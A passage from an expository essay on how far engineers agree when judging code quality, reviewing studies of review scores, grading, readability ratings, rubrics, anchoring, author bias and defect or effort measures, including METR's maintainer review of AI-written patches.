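The people in that survey had nothing at stake. In a working project, a low score means more work for the author and may delay a release. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2020) studied 49,694 patches from four large open-source projects. Each patch had more than one reviewer. Nova and Neutron belong to the cloud platform OpenStack, and QtBase and Qt Creator belong to Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces.

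Any reviewer in these projects can give a patch +1 or −1 to show support or disagreement. Members of the core team can also give +2, which approves the patch, or −2, which blocks it. Hirao and colleagues called a patch divergent if the same version of it received both positive and negative scores. That was true of 15% of patches in Qt Creator, 19% in QtBase, 32% in Nova and 37% in Neutron.

Qt's developers may seem to agree more than OpenStack's only because fewer of them reviewed each patch. Patches in this sample typically had about two reviewers in the Qt projects and about four in the OpenStack ones. If every reviewer voted against one patch in ten at random, two reviewers would split on 18% of patches and four would split on 34%. Those figures are close to the real ones, even though such reviewers would agree no more often than chance, so the share of split votes can't show how well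 real reviewers agree.

Most of the splits were mild. Only 7% to 9% of the divergent patches had a −2, and fewer than 1% of all patches had both a +2 and a −2. A −1 often means "fix this first", and one reviewer may have noticed something that another missed. The projects still merged 71% of the patches whose positive and negative scores were equally strong.

Serious disagreements between reviewers are rare but can do harm. In one QtBase review, a core member approved a patch and another, who wanted it to cover more, blocked it. They argued for five days without agreeing. The patch's author, who had contributed several before, stayed out of the discussion, abandoned the patch a month later and never submitted another to the project.

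These votes also aren't independent, because reviewers can see earlier scores. In 70% of divergent patches, the positive score came first. Hirao and colleagues looked at the five most active reviewers in each project and found that 16 of the 20 were more likely to block a patch others had supported than to approve one others had opposed. Some may feel they have to speak up before a patch goes in, but not vote when someone else has already objected. If so, the data understate disagreement, since a reviewer who likes a patch but sees a −1 on it may never vote.

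### A second look at patches the projects had already merged

In March 2026 the evaluator METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed patches without knowing whether their project had accepted them. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people, and they weren't told which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, and the maintainers approved 32 of them (68%).

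Since maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that were good enough to merge, expecting 100% from an AI model would be unfair. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. The AI patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (August and September 2025), all well behind the models of December 2026.

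Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than those from the benchmark's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Taste can't explain all of these rejections, because the maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. METR does not present the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt each, while human authors usually revise their work after feedback.

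The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. The true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted score of 63% if the true approval rate were 54%, and about 42% if it were 80%.

METR treats the refusals of human patches mainly as noise, and the maintainers' ratings give some support for that. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. So most of the refusals were probably about finishing touches, where personal preference can most affect the decision.

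The patches were old and the reviewers were current maintainers, so standards may also have changed in between. If a project has tightened its rules on naming or documentation since it merged a patch, a maintainer might be right to reject that patch today even if the original approval was also right.

The setting was also artificial. Projects normally run automated checks that enforce formatting and repeat the tests, but METR couldn't run them on old versions of the code. It could only tell the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. The maintainers could ask for changes without any further work, and no author was there to answer. In a real review, the same request would have started another round of review, after which the patch might well have been merged. Other features of the study made approval more likely. The maintainers ignored missing tests, as METR had asked, and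 may have recognised some patches that their project had merged.

METR's data can't separate these explanations because no two maintainers judged the same patch under the same conditions. Scikit-learn had two maintainers in the study, but METR divided the patches between them. The 68% measures how often a current maintainer's verdict matched the project's past decision, not how often reviewers agreed with each other. Noise probably explains a good part of the refusals, but the study doesn't establish how much.

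The comparison between projects has the same problem. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. One person judged every pytest patch, so the larger gap there could come from stricter project standards or from a stricter reviewer.

### Readability: ten professionals and 121 students

In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues asked ten Java developers at the software company JetBrains to rate the same 30 pieces of code. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo had written the code to solve programming puzzles, and no piece was longer than 50 lines. The developers scored each piece on a five-point scale for readability and for 12 related aspects.

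The intraclass correlation measures agreement as, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of code rather than between the raters. It was 0.78 for readability, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among the related aspects, it was 0.81 for whether the code separated its functions logically, 0.69 for whether it used named constants (one reviewer's complaint about the shipping function), 0.67 for naming and 0.53 for whether the code followed familiar patterns. It was −0.03 for the visual balance of coloured blocks on the screen, and Sergeyuk and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't understand that question.

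A value of 0.78 sounds high, but it could mean two very different things. Researchers can calculate the intraclass correlation for one typical rater or for the average of the whole panel, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't specify which they used. Averages are more reliable because individual quirks partly cancel out. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

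$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the 0.78 is for the average of ten developers, $r$ is only about 0.26. So a single JetBrains developer might be either a good or a rather poor guide to what colleagues find readable.

In an earlier study, Sergeyuk and colleagues had found less agreement among developers from different companies. They suggest that the JetBrains developers agreed more because they worked on a shared codebase. That would fit the low dissent within one company in the 2020 survey. But their earlier study was also missing many ratings, which may have affected its result.

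The best-known readability ratings come from Buse and Weimer, who asked 121 computer science students to rate 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5, without telling them what "readable" meant. The Shape of Code's *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* reanalyses the ratings by year of study, leaving out a handful of postgraduates. Agreement was low in every group but rose with experience, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.14 for first-year students, 0.28 for second-years and 0.33 for third- and fourth-years. It might be higher still among professionals, but the students weren't followed over time, so some of the rise may be due to students dropping out before the later years.

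Two students picked at random would disagree a lot about which code was readable, but large groups of students agree closely when their ratings are pooled. The Shape of Code combines each year group's answers into one ranking of the 100 pieces of code. The rankings by the second-years and the oldest students had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.82, which means they put about 91% of pairs in the same order.

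### Code smells

Code smells are apparently no easier to agree on than readability, even though they have names and definitions. Lewowski and Madeyski (2022), in *How far are we from reproducible research on code smell detection?*, cite recent research in which even software developers agreed little about what counts as a smell. They find it odd that some automatic detectors are nevertheless reported to be highly accurate.

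*Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure?* (Masoumzadeh, Saavedra and colleagues, 2024) examined smells in scripts that set up servers. The "experts" were seven graduate students, each with about five years' experience in computing. Three of them checked each of 241 scripts for nine security problems, such as passwords written directly into the code. At least one of the three dissented on 46.3% of the 378 problems in the resulting dataset. The real disagreement rate was probably higher, because the dataset leaves out most of the problems that only one person reported.

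Masoumzadeh and colleagues analysed ratings of Java code by 26 professional developers and reported disagreement in 1.6% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the previous one, because it counts only cases in which raters named different smells. If one developer called a class far too large and another saw nothing wrong with it, that didn't count as disagreement.

### Grading student programs, and grading them twice

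Universities often have several people mark the same kind of program, which makes agreement easier to study. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 graders, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students. Most were experienced programmers, but 21 had never graded before. They worked in seven groups of four, and everyone in a group marked the same 40 first-year Java assignments. They used a rubric from the course and gave letter grades on a 14-step scale.

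The average alpha was 0.22 for correctness, 0.10 for elegance, and about 0.05 for both readability and documentation. One program received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. It completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Two graders penalised this heavily and the other two mostly overlooked it.

These alphas are low partly for the same reason that kappa was low for the dogs: most verdicts were alike. Only about 10% of the assignments got less than a B−. Messer and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to such bunching. It averaged about 0.6 for all four criteria, much higher than the alphas but still below the 0.667 that researchers commonly require for even tentative conclusions. The graders agreed that most of the programs were fairly good but hardly agreed on which were better.

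Some disagreement between people may arise because each person's own ratings vary. To test this, Messer and colleagues repeated one assignment from the first batch in the second. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades again. On average, the second grade differed from the first by 1.8 steps for correctness, where a step is the distance from A to A−, and by 1.3 to 1.6 steps for the other criteria. In interviews, 24 of the 28 graders said they had been consistent.

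In *Reliability in the Assessment of Program Quality by Teaching Assistants* (Scott and Ghinea, 2015), five teaching assistants, each with more than a year's experience, rated 12 student programs as pass, merit or distinction. Two weeks later they rated the same programs again, in a new order and with the variable names and some other details changed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.84 between each assistant's first and second ratings, 0.61 between different assistants, and 0.52 between the assistants and a team of faculty. Each assistant seems to have had a fairly stable standard, but the standards differed from one assistant to another.

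The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a change of one or two steps on a 14-step scale often wouldn't show up on a three-step scale. The assistants were also more experienced. Still, neither study is strong evidence of how consistently a working engineer would judge code, since one repeated only a single program and the other had only five raters.

### What one opinion is worth

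In these studies, people agreed more often than chance would predict, but mainly on broad verdicts. Messer's graders were most consistent about the worst programs and least consistent about the middle grades, from C− to B+. METR's maintainers thought most of the human patches were nearly ready but still rejected a third of them. When a team chooses between two competent patches, the differences are usually small, and one reviewer's preference is then least useful for predicting what other reviewers would prefer.

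The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how quickly reliability rises as raters are added. The first column of results below uses an assumed reliability of 0.3 for one rater, close to that of Buse and Weimer's older students. The second uses 0.5, a more hopeful guess for professionals.

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average if one rater's is 0.3 | If one rater's is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
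| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The formula assumes that raters' quirks are independent, and averaging does not remove a preference that they all share. The formula still gives a rough idea of how far to trust ratings from the usual number of reviewers. Most classes in the 2020 dataset had about three raters, which would leave a good deal of chance in the labels. The open-source team that Cate audited used single reviewers, so the top row of the table applies to it.

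## Why experienced engineers disagree

Averaging several reviewers is a good remedy for random scatter, but it can bury something that only one of them has noticed. So it matters why they disagree. Two engineers could fall out over the one-line shipping function for any of four reasons:

- They have different standards. Both understand the code, but unnamed numbers bother one more than the other.
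- They know different things about the project. One has heard that the shop will change its prices next month, which makes names for the numbers more useful.
- They read the code differently. One sees that `max(0, weight_kg - 2) * 1.5` charges only for the weight above two kilograms, and the other thinks it charges for the whole parcel.
- Chance plays a part. One of them was in a hurry, and would have given a different verdict on a quieter day.

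A test can settle the misreading and a short message can pass on the news about prices, but neither will do much to resolve a difference in standards. In the open-source team that Cate audited, only half the reviewers ever raised the architecture rule that came up most often in reviews, so an author's chance of hearing about it depended on who picked up the patch.

Reviewers reject many pull requests because of facts about the project. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 pull requests by AI agents that popular open-source projects had rejected. Only 35.7% showed a clear fault, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. A reviewer who saw only the code would have had little chance of predicting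 many of these decisions.

### Three kinds of noise

In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein classify disagreement in another way, by its pattern rather than its cause. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises their three kinds. Level noise is variation between raters' averages, as when one judge passes harsher sentences than another. Pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

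In this invented example, two reviewers score three patches out of 10, then score them again a month later without remembering them.

| Reviewer | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10, then 8 | 5, then 7 | 6, then 6 | 7 |
| Eli | 4, then 4 | 7, then 5 | 4, then 6 | 5 |

Dana's average is two points higher than Eli's, which is level noise. The gap also varies by patch. Averaged over both dates, Dana is five points above Eli on patch A, equal on B and one point above on C. These departures from the two-point gap are pattern noise. Perhaps A is very compact, which Dana likes, and B consists of many small functions, which Eli likes. Dana's drop from 10 to 8 on patch A is occasion noise, since the patch hasn't changed.

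The three kinds of noise, measured as variances (average squared deviations), add up to the total scatter around each patch's average. Here level noise makes up 35% of that scatter, pattern noise 41% and occasion noise 24%. The split matters because the remedies differ. Asking each reviewer to pick the best patch removes level noise, but Dana would still pick A and Eli would still pick B. Asking Dana to look again reduces only occasion noise.

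Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to the employee's actual performance and that the rest is noise. To get a comparable figure for code, several people would have to rate the same code more than once, and few studies are set up that way.

Noise here means *unwanted* scatter, and a table of scores can't show which scatter is unwanted. If Eli gave patch A a low score after noticing that another function already does the same job, the calculation would still count that score as noise, even though it would be the most useful one in the table.

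Occasion noise affects experienced professionals as well as beginners like most of the student graders in the study by Messer and colleagues. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced consultants to estimate how many hours various programming tasks would take them. The consultants worked in three sessions about a month apart, and six tasks came up twice. On average, the higher of a consultant's two estimates exceeded the lower by 71%. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30 hours for the same task. The average gap was 93% when both estimates were above eight hours, so small tasks don't explain the inconsistency. However, the study included only seven people and measured forecasts of effort, and ratings on a five-point quality scale have less room to vary.

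Working reviewers also seem to be inconsistent. Cate found 65 cases in which a reviewer raised a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. The missed problem was often in a side change, so limited attention probably explains some of the misses. AI agents matched the cases and could see the reviewers' old comments, so the count is approximate.

### Google's experiment with rubrics

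*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the rubric matters, meaning the written list of requirements that raters apply to a piece of code. The team, all at Google, took 52 machine-written patches for five bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a program as it runs and report errors such as reading memory before anything has been stored there. Every patch made the failing test pass, so the raters had to decide whether it was a valid fix or had only silenced the test.

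For each bug, three of the researchers read the report and the original developers' fix, then each wrote a rubric independently. They judged all 52 patches as valid or invalid with their own rubrics, and also with a colleague's. Later, three new people judged the same patches with rubrics the first three had written together.

| Who judged | With which rubrics | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters | Each rater's own | 0.31 |
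| One rater, compared with himself or herself | Own and a colleague's | 0.35, 0.36 and 0.49 |
| Two raters | The same one, written by one of the pair | 0.53, 0.67 and 0.84 |
| Three new raters | Jointly written | 0.66 |

Changing the rubric altered a person's verdicts almost as much as changing the person did. For comparison, pairs of raters who each used their own rubric had kappas of 0.19 to 0.39. Some of the rubric's apparent effect must be occasion noise, which wasn't measured separately because nobody judged the patches twice with the same rubric. But occasion noise can't explain all of it, because two people sharing a rubric agreed more closely than one person using two.

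Shi and colleagues list four main reasons why the original raters disagreed. The raters understood the root cause of a bug differently, disagreed about whether to accept unnecessary changes, had different requirements beyond making the code work, and sometimes misunderstood the code. The joint rubrics addressed differences in both how raters understood the code and what they required of a fix. They stated the root cause, listed what a valid fix must do, and gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions.

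The 52 patches cover only five bugs. With about ten patches per bug, one disagreement over a root cause could change many verdicts at once, so the patches provide much less independent evidence than 52 patches for separate bugs would. The first raters also wrote the paper and knew what it was testing. Before writing the joint rubrics, they had discussed their disagreements about these same patches, so the rubrics could already settle disputes that the new raters would face. The 0.66 might well have been lower on new bugs.

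### What a shared rubric leaves unsolved

A larger test in the same paper suggests that it would have been only a little lower. Three raters judged each of 115 patches for 48 bugs, using rubrics that an AI model had drafted and people had corrected. All three agreed on 81 patches, or 70%. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have been unanimous on about 29%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60. In 15 of the 34 disputed cases, a rater had overlooked or failed to apply something the rubric required. Nine disputes were about unnecessary changes, eight came from unclear rubrics, and two were about whether the patched code worked.

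The graders in the study by Messer and colleagues also shared a rubric, but they agreed far less. One student's program got a C, a B−, an A− and an A++ for elegance. The grader who gave the C objected to repetitive code, while the one who gave the A− called the implementation solid. Their rubric had to cover every program a first-year might write, so it used phrases such as "unnecessarily complex", which each grader could interpret differently. Shi and colleagues had a separate rubric for every bug, and whoever drafted it could consult the developers' eventual fix, which doesn't exist yet during ordinary code review. Their raters also judged whether a bug fix was valid, which is usually a narrower question than whether code is elegant.

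Even a precise rubric can lead raters to agree on a doubtful verdict. An example rubric in the Google paper concerns a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. The rubric specifies the variable's starting value, but also requires the patch to set it in the class definition. Setting it in every constructor, the code that runs when the program creates an object, would also fix the error. There may be good reasons to prefer the first method, but raters who follow the rubric will unanimously reject the second, and their perfect kappa will show only that they all applied the same rule.

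People had to change 44 of the 50 rubrics drafted by the AI model. They removed unnecessary requirements from 31 and loosened 10 that would have accepted only fixes resembling the original. Nine drafts contained factual errors, such as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. Raters who applied the uncorrected drafts would have agreed to reject some good patches, as the AI judge in the same paper did.

A rubric mostly replaces several people's standards with one. This helps a lot when an author would otherwise have to guess what each reviewer wants. But if a team adopts the rule "no unnamed numbers", its reviewers will all reject the one-line shipping function, and the team will know no more than before about which version is easier to maintain.

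### Hints that change the rating

The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* distinguishes noise from bias using the example of a fingerprint analyst who examines the same print twice. A change in the verdict is noise if the analyst has learned nothing new, and bias if it happened because somebody mentioned the ballistics evidence. Code reviewers also see information other than the code, including automated grades and colleagues' votes.

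Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they saw first. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues tested it in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) by asking 43 master's students to work through three Java methods and rate how hard each was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Beside the code was an official-looking difficulty score, which the researchers had made up. One group always saw a 4 and the other an 8. For the same code, the average rating was 5.1 in the first group and 6.9 in the second. The fake score had no detectable effect on how quickly and correctly the students worked out the code's results, which was the study's measure of understanding.

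Some of that shift may have been sensible. The researchers introduced the score with two examples in which it looked accurate, and told students who asked that experts had developed it. Someone torn between a 5 and a 7 could reasonably trust a score that seemed reliable. But the students had no way of knowing that the score was unreliable, and few working engineers have checked the scores their own tools display.

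A second experiment, *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022), used a less prominent hint with 206 students and 50 others, nearly all of them software professionals. Before seeing a single Java method, some participants read that an expert system had rated it 3 out of 10 for difficulty, some read 8 out of 10, and the rest got no hint. For the harder of the two methods, students gave an average rating of 4.7 after the low hint, 5.3 without a hint and 6.2 after the high one. The pattern was less clear for the easier method, which students rated as slightly easier after the high hint than without one. Across the whole experiment, the choice of method influenced ratings about two and a half times as much as the hint did.

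Wyrich and colleagues conclude that the hints affected students and professionals equally, after finding no difference between the groups. But the experiment could easily have missed a difference, because the 50 non-students were spread over six conditions, one of which had only two people.

Anchoring can make reviewers seem to agree more than they do. If two reviewers see the same automated grade before they start, it will pull their ratings toward each other, and their measured agreement (kappa) may rise even though neither understands the code any better. If they see different grades, some of their apparent disagreement about the code will come from the grades.

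### Who wrote the code

The author's name can also influence a reviewer, and at first sight the effect looks large. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno et al., 2026) modelled which pull requests get merged, using 6,618 by people and 33,596 by AI agents. Facts about the submitter, such as their number of followers, accounted for 69% of the model's explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for those by agents.

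But the 69% is weak evidence of bias, because one of those facts is whether the submitter also did the merging. That was true of 58% of the merged human pull requests, and it multiplied the odds of a merge by about 219. People who have permission to merge their own work usually do so, which reveals almost nothing about how reviewers treat a stranger. The data are also purely correlational, and submitters with a long record may write better patches.

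Experiments can do better by keeping the code the same. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) analyzed about 60,000 practice job interviews in which programmers solved problems over live video. Women's code quality ratings were 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, and automated measures of performance explained only half of the gap. The researchers then gave a sample of the same code to new evaluators, without the video. The gap disappeared, whether the evaluators saw the programmer's first name or only initials. In this setting, the bias seems to have come from the personal interaction, since seeing the code and the name was not enough to produce it.

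That result is mildly encouraging for written code review, but it doesn't show that such review is free of bias. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the amount of pushback engineers at Google received on their code varied with all four characteristics. The study compared real changes by different people, so it couldn't hold the code constant as an experiment can.

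Reviewers' judgements also depend on how they believe the author worked. In the working paper *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python, and those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. There is some reason to rate the person lower, because code written with help is weaker evidence of its author's skill. But that doesn't justify the larger penalty for women and older workers.

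Hiding the author's name is the obvious way to reduce reviewers' bias. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, tried this at Google in 2019 with 300 engineers and 5,217 reviews. Reviewers still correctly guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews, mostly from the part of the code being changed or the kind of change. Hiding names did not measurably change the time spent reviewing, and developers were no more likely to reverse the changes later, but the study didn't test whether bias fell.

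Reviewers in that experiment could click a button to reveal the author's name, but did so in only about 1% of reviews. Some of their reasons were good, such as needing to know how much the author already understood or whether the author had permission to make the change. One reviewer saw that somebody was adding themselves to the list of people in charge of some code, and reasonably wanted to know who it was.

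An author's record is fair evidence about things the reviewer can't see in the code. Suppose 10% of a newcomer's patches contain a serious bug, against 2% of a veteran's, and a review catches four in five such bugs. After a review that finds nothing, the chance that a bug remains is about 2.2% for the newcomer and 0.4% for the veteran, so it makes sense to give the newcomer's patch a second reviewer. The record can also inform a decision to merge, or how long to spend looking for defects. It shouldn't affect a rating of readability, because the reviewer can see the variable names, and they are equally clear whoever typed them.

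The record also has to be the author's own. Marking someone down because of their age or gender means judging them by a guess about a group. Amer and colleagues found that evaluators who didn't know the authors' gender rated women's code no lower than men's, so guessing that women's code was worse would have been wrong for that sample.

Even a genuine track record can mislead, because it depends on how hard people looked for bugs. If reviewers approve a veteran's patches with little scrutiny, they'll find fewer of the bugs in them. The veteran's record will then look better than the code deserves, and reviewers will check the next patch even less carefully.

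## What a verdict on code quality can be checked against

A count of past bugs, like the veteran's, is only one of the yardsticks that people use to check verdicts on code. Five are in common use:

| Yardstick | What it measures | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of several raters | Whether a verdict matches what most engineers think | Skilled people's time for every piece of code |
| The maintainer's decision | Whether the project accepted the change | Almost nothing, since projects record it anyway |
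| Known or planted defects | Whether a rater finds particular faults | Work to collect or create the faults and confirm them |
| Later defects and reverted changes | Whether the code caused trouble that somebody noticed | Little money, but months or years of waiting |
| Time that other developers need | How hard the code is to understand or change | Wages for many developers doing the same task |

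A verdict on code quality can be checked against whether a maintainer merges the code, how other engineers rate it, or whether bugs are later reported in it. A patch can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a maintainer might merge a patch that most engineers would rate poorly, and the code might then run for years without a reported bug.

### Opinions and decisions

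Professionals had to give at least 1,557 ratings to produce the 519 consensus labels in the 2020 maintainability dataset. But a consensus, even among unlimited raters, shows only what engineers believe. A judge scored against it will gain points for sharing their mistakes and lose points where its own beliefs are better founded.

A maintainer's decision is easier to collect and has real consequences for the project. But it often depends on facts outside the code, and it is weak evidence of quality if nobody looked closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

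*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Longer pull requests, in which many lines need no comment, may explain some of that fall. Still, a merge in 2026 is probably weaker evidence that somebody read the code and liked it than a merge in 2024 was. An AI judge that predicted every merge correctly might therefore have learned only which code busy people let through.

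### Known and planted defects

Lists of known defects come closer to a factual check. Researchers can use bugs that developers have already fixed, or plant new ones in working code by, say, changing `weight_kg - 2` to `weight_kg - 3`. They know exactly where each planted bug is, but such small edits may be easier to spot than a mistake caused by a misunderstanding between two teams.

A list of known bugs is rarely complete. Suppose some code contains ten bugs, and researchers know about six of them. A reviewer reports eight problems: four from the list, three real bugs that nobody knew about, and one false alarm. Scored against the list, the reviewer's precision is 50%, but the actual figure is 88%. An incomplete list penalises thorough reviewers most, unless somebody checks each unlisted report by hand.

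A defect list also doesn't measure maintainability. The version of the shipping function called `f(a, b, c)` is harder to maintain than the original but has the same bugs.

### Fifteen times as many defects

In *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg (2022) tested whether bad ratings predict real trouble. They compared files' Code Health, CodeScene's score based on code smells, with the work developers did on those files. The 30,737 files came from 39 commercial codebases, and the records covered 6 to 12 months. The companies logged their tasks, including reported defects, in the task tracker Jira.

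| Code Health category | Files | Average defects per file | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 130 hours |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 232 hours |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 292 hours |

CodeScene's figures of 15 times the defects and 124% more time come from these averages. The longest tasks took about nine times as long in alert files as in healthy ones.

These hours are probably elapsed time rather than working time. They are counted from when a developer marks a task as in progress to the last saved change for it, and 130 hours of actual work would take more than three weeks. If one saved change touches five files, each file is assigned the full time. A messy file that developers usually change along with many others will therefore look slow to change even if the work on it was quick.

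Tornhill worked at CodeScene, which sells the metric, and Borg later joined the company. All the codebases in the paper belonged to CodeScene users. Tornhill and Borg kept how they selected the codebases confidential, but they published anonymised data so that others could check the calculations.

A more serious problem is that the 15-fold difference is in defects per file, not per line. If alert files were ten times as long as healthy ones, the difference per line would be only 1.5-fold. Files that are used or edited often also have more chances to accumulate defects. A defect is counted only after somebody reports it and changes the file to fix it, so a file that nobody uses or edits will have no recorded defects.

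Tornhill and Borg did check size, and found that the number of lines added to a file had a correlation of only 0.13 with the time that tasks took, compared with −0.58 for Code Health. But lines added aren't the same as file length, and the check didn't cover defects. They also acknowledge that cause and effect could run the other way, since years of hurried bug fixes can make a file ugly. A follow-up with 79 projects, *Increasing, not Diminishing* (2024), again found faster development in healthier code, though its results were less certain for time than for defects.

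### Is it only size?

Critics of code metrics have a simple explanation for results like these. According to *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022), they argue that size is the only metric that predicts maintenance to any extent, and that the others work only because they correlate with size. If they are right, a company could count lines of code instead of paying for a tool that measures the other metrics.

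An influential 2001 study by El Emam and colleagues supports the critics. In 174 classes from one telecommunications system, most of the metrics it examined stopped predicting defects after an adjustment for class size. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of size again, using 23 systems and seven metrics. Size consistently accounted for the link to defects for only one metric, the number of other classes to which a class is connected. For the other six, whether size accounted for the link varied from system to system.

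In *Revisiting the debate*, Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. They recorded how much developers later changed about 730,000 Java methods (the equivalent of functions) from 47 open-source projects. Code metrics predicted these changes well when the team ignored method size. The metrics also predicted changes well when divided by the number of lines, which many researchers had considered a sufficient correction for size.

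Dividing a metric by length isn't enough to remove the effect of size. A one-line function with no decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 1 per line, while a 50-line function with nine decisions scores 10, or 0.2 per line. The raw score rises with size and the score per line falls, so both still depend on size. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore tested whether each metric improved a prediction that already included size. The metrics did help, but how much depended on the length of the methods and on which kind of change they were used to predict.

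Adjusting for size can also go too far. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) points out that connecting a class to more of the others usually takes extra lines. Adjusting for size therefore estimates the effect of adding connections while length stays the same, which seldom happens in real programs. The 15-fold difference in *Code Red* would probably shrink a good deal if it were adjusted for size and activity, but it might not disappear.

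### Paying people to change the code

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to time developers as they change code they didn't write. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues had a rare opportunity to compare these times across four versions of the same web-based system, built by different companies. When the systems needed updating, the researchers hired six professional developers, who each carried out three tasks on one system and then repeated them on another. A plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file.

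The researchers then tried to explain why some files took longer. The developer, the system and whether it was the first or second round accounted for 15% of the variation. Adding counts of 12 code smells raised this to 36%, then adding file length raised it to 42%, and adding the number of changes made to the file during the work raised it to 58%. Removing the smells again left the figure at 58%. With file length and number of changes in the model, none of the 12 smells was associated with significantly more effort, and one was associated with less.

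That is strong evidence against worrying much about these 12 smells, but the last adjustment, for the number of changes, may hide some of the extra work they cause. If a confusing class makes a developer's first attempt fail, she has to change it again, and holding the number of changes constant leaves that wasted time out of the comparison. When the model adjusted for length but not for the number of changes, one smell, code that relies heavily on another class's data, was still associated with extra effort.

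Long files took more time, but splitting them up may not save time. Two of the systems had similar total lengths, but one had files about twice as long. That system took about 17 hours to update, compared with 28 for the other, with both times adjusted for practice.

In the most extreme case, one developer took almost twice as long as another on the same system in the same round. With differences that large, an experiment needs many people to detect a modest effect of the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. About half added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without AI assistants. The other 75 each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended it without AI.

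People who received code written with AI help took a median of 136 minutes, and those who received code written without it took 173. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' finished programs also had nearly the same Code Health and test coverage.

The study found no sign that AI help made the code much harder to change, but it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers wanted 128 people for the second stage but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to replace many of the recorded times with participants' own estimates. The AI users in the first stage had chosen to use AI and included slightly more Java beginners, so any difference might have come from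 the programmers instead of the tools. The lead author works at CodeScene, whose score was one of the measures.

The tools date from late 2024, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so the experiment can't establish how maintainable code from December 2026 agents is. It also involved adding just one feature to a small program, so it can't establish what happens after years of such additions.

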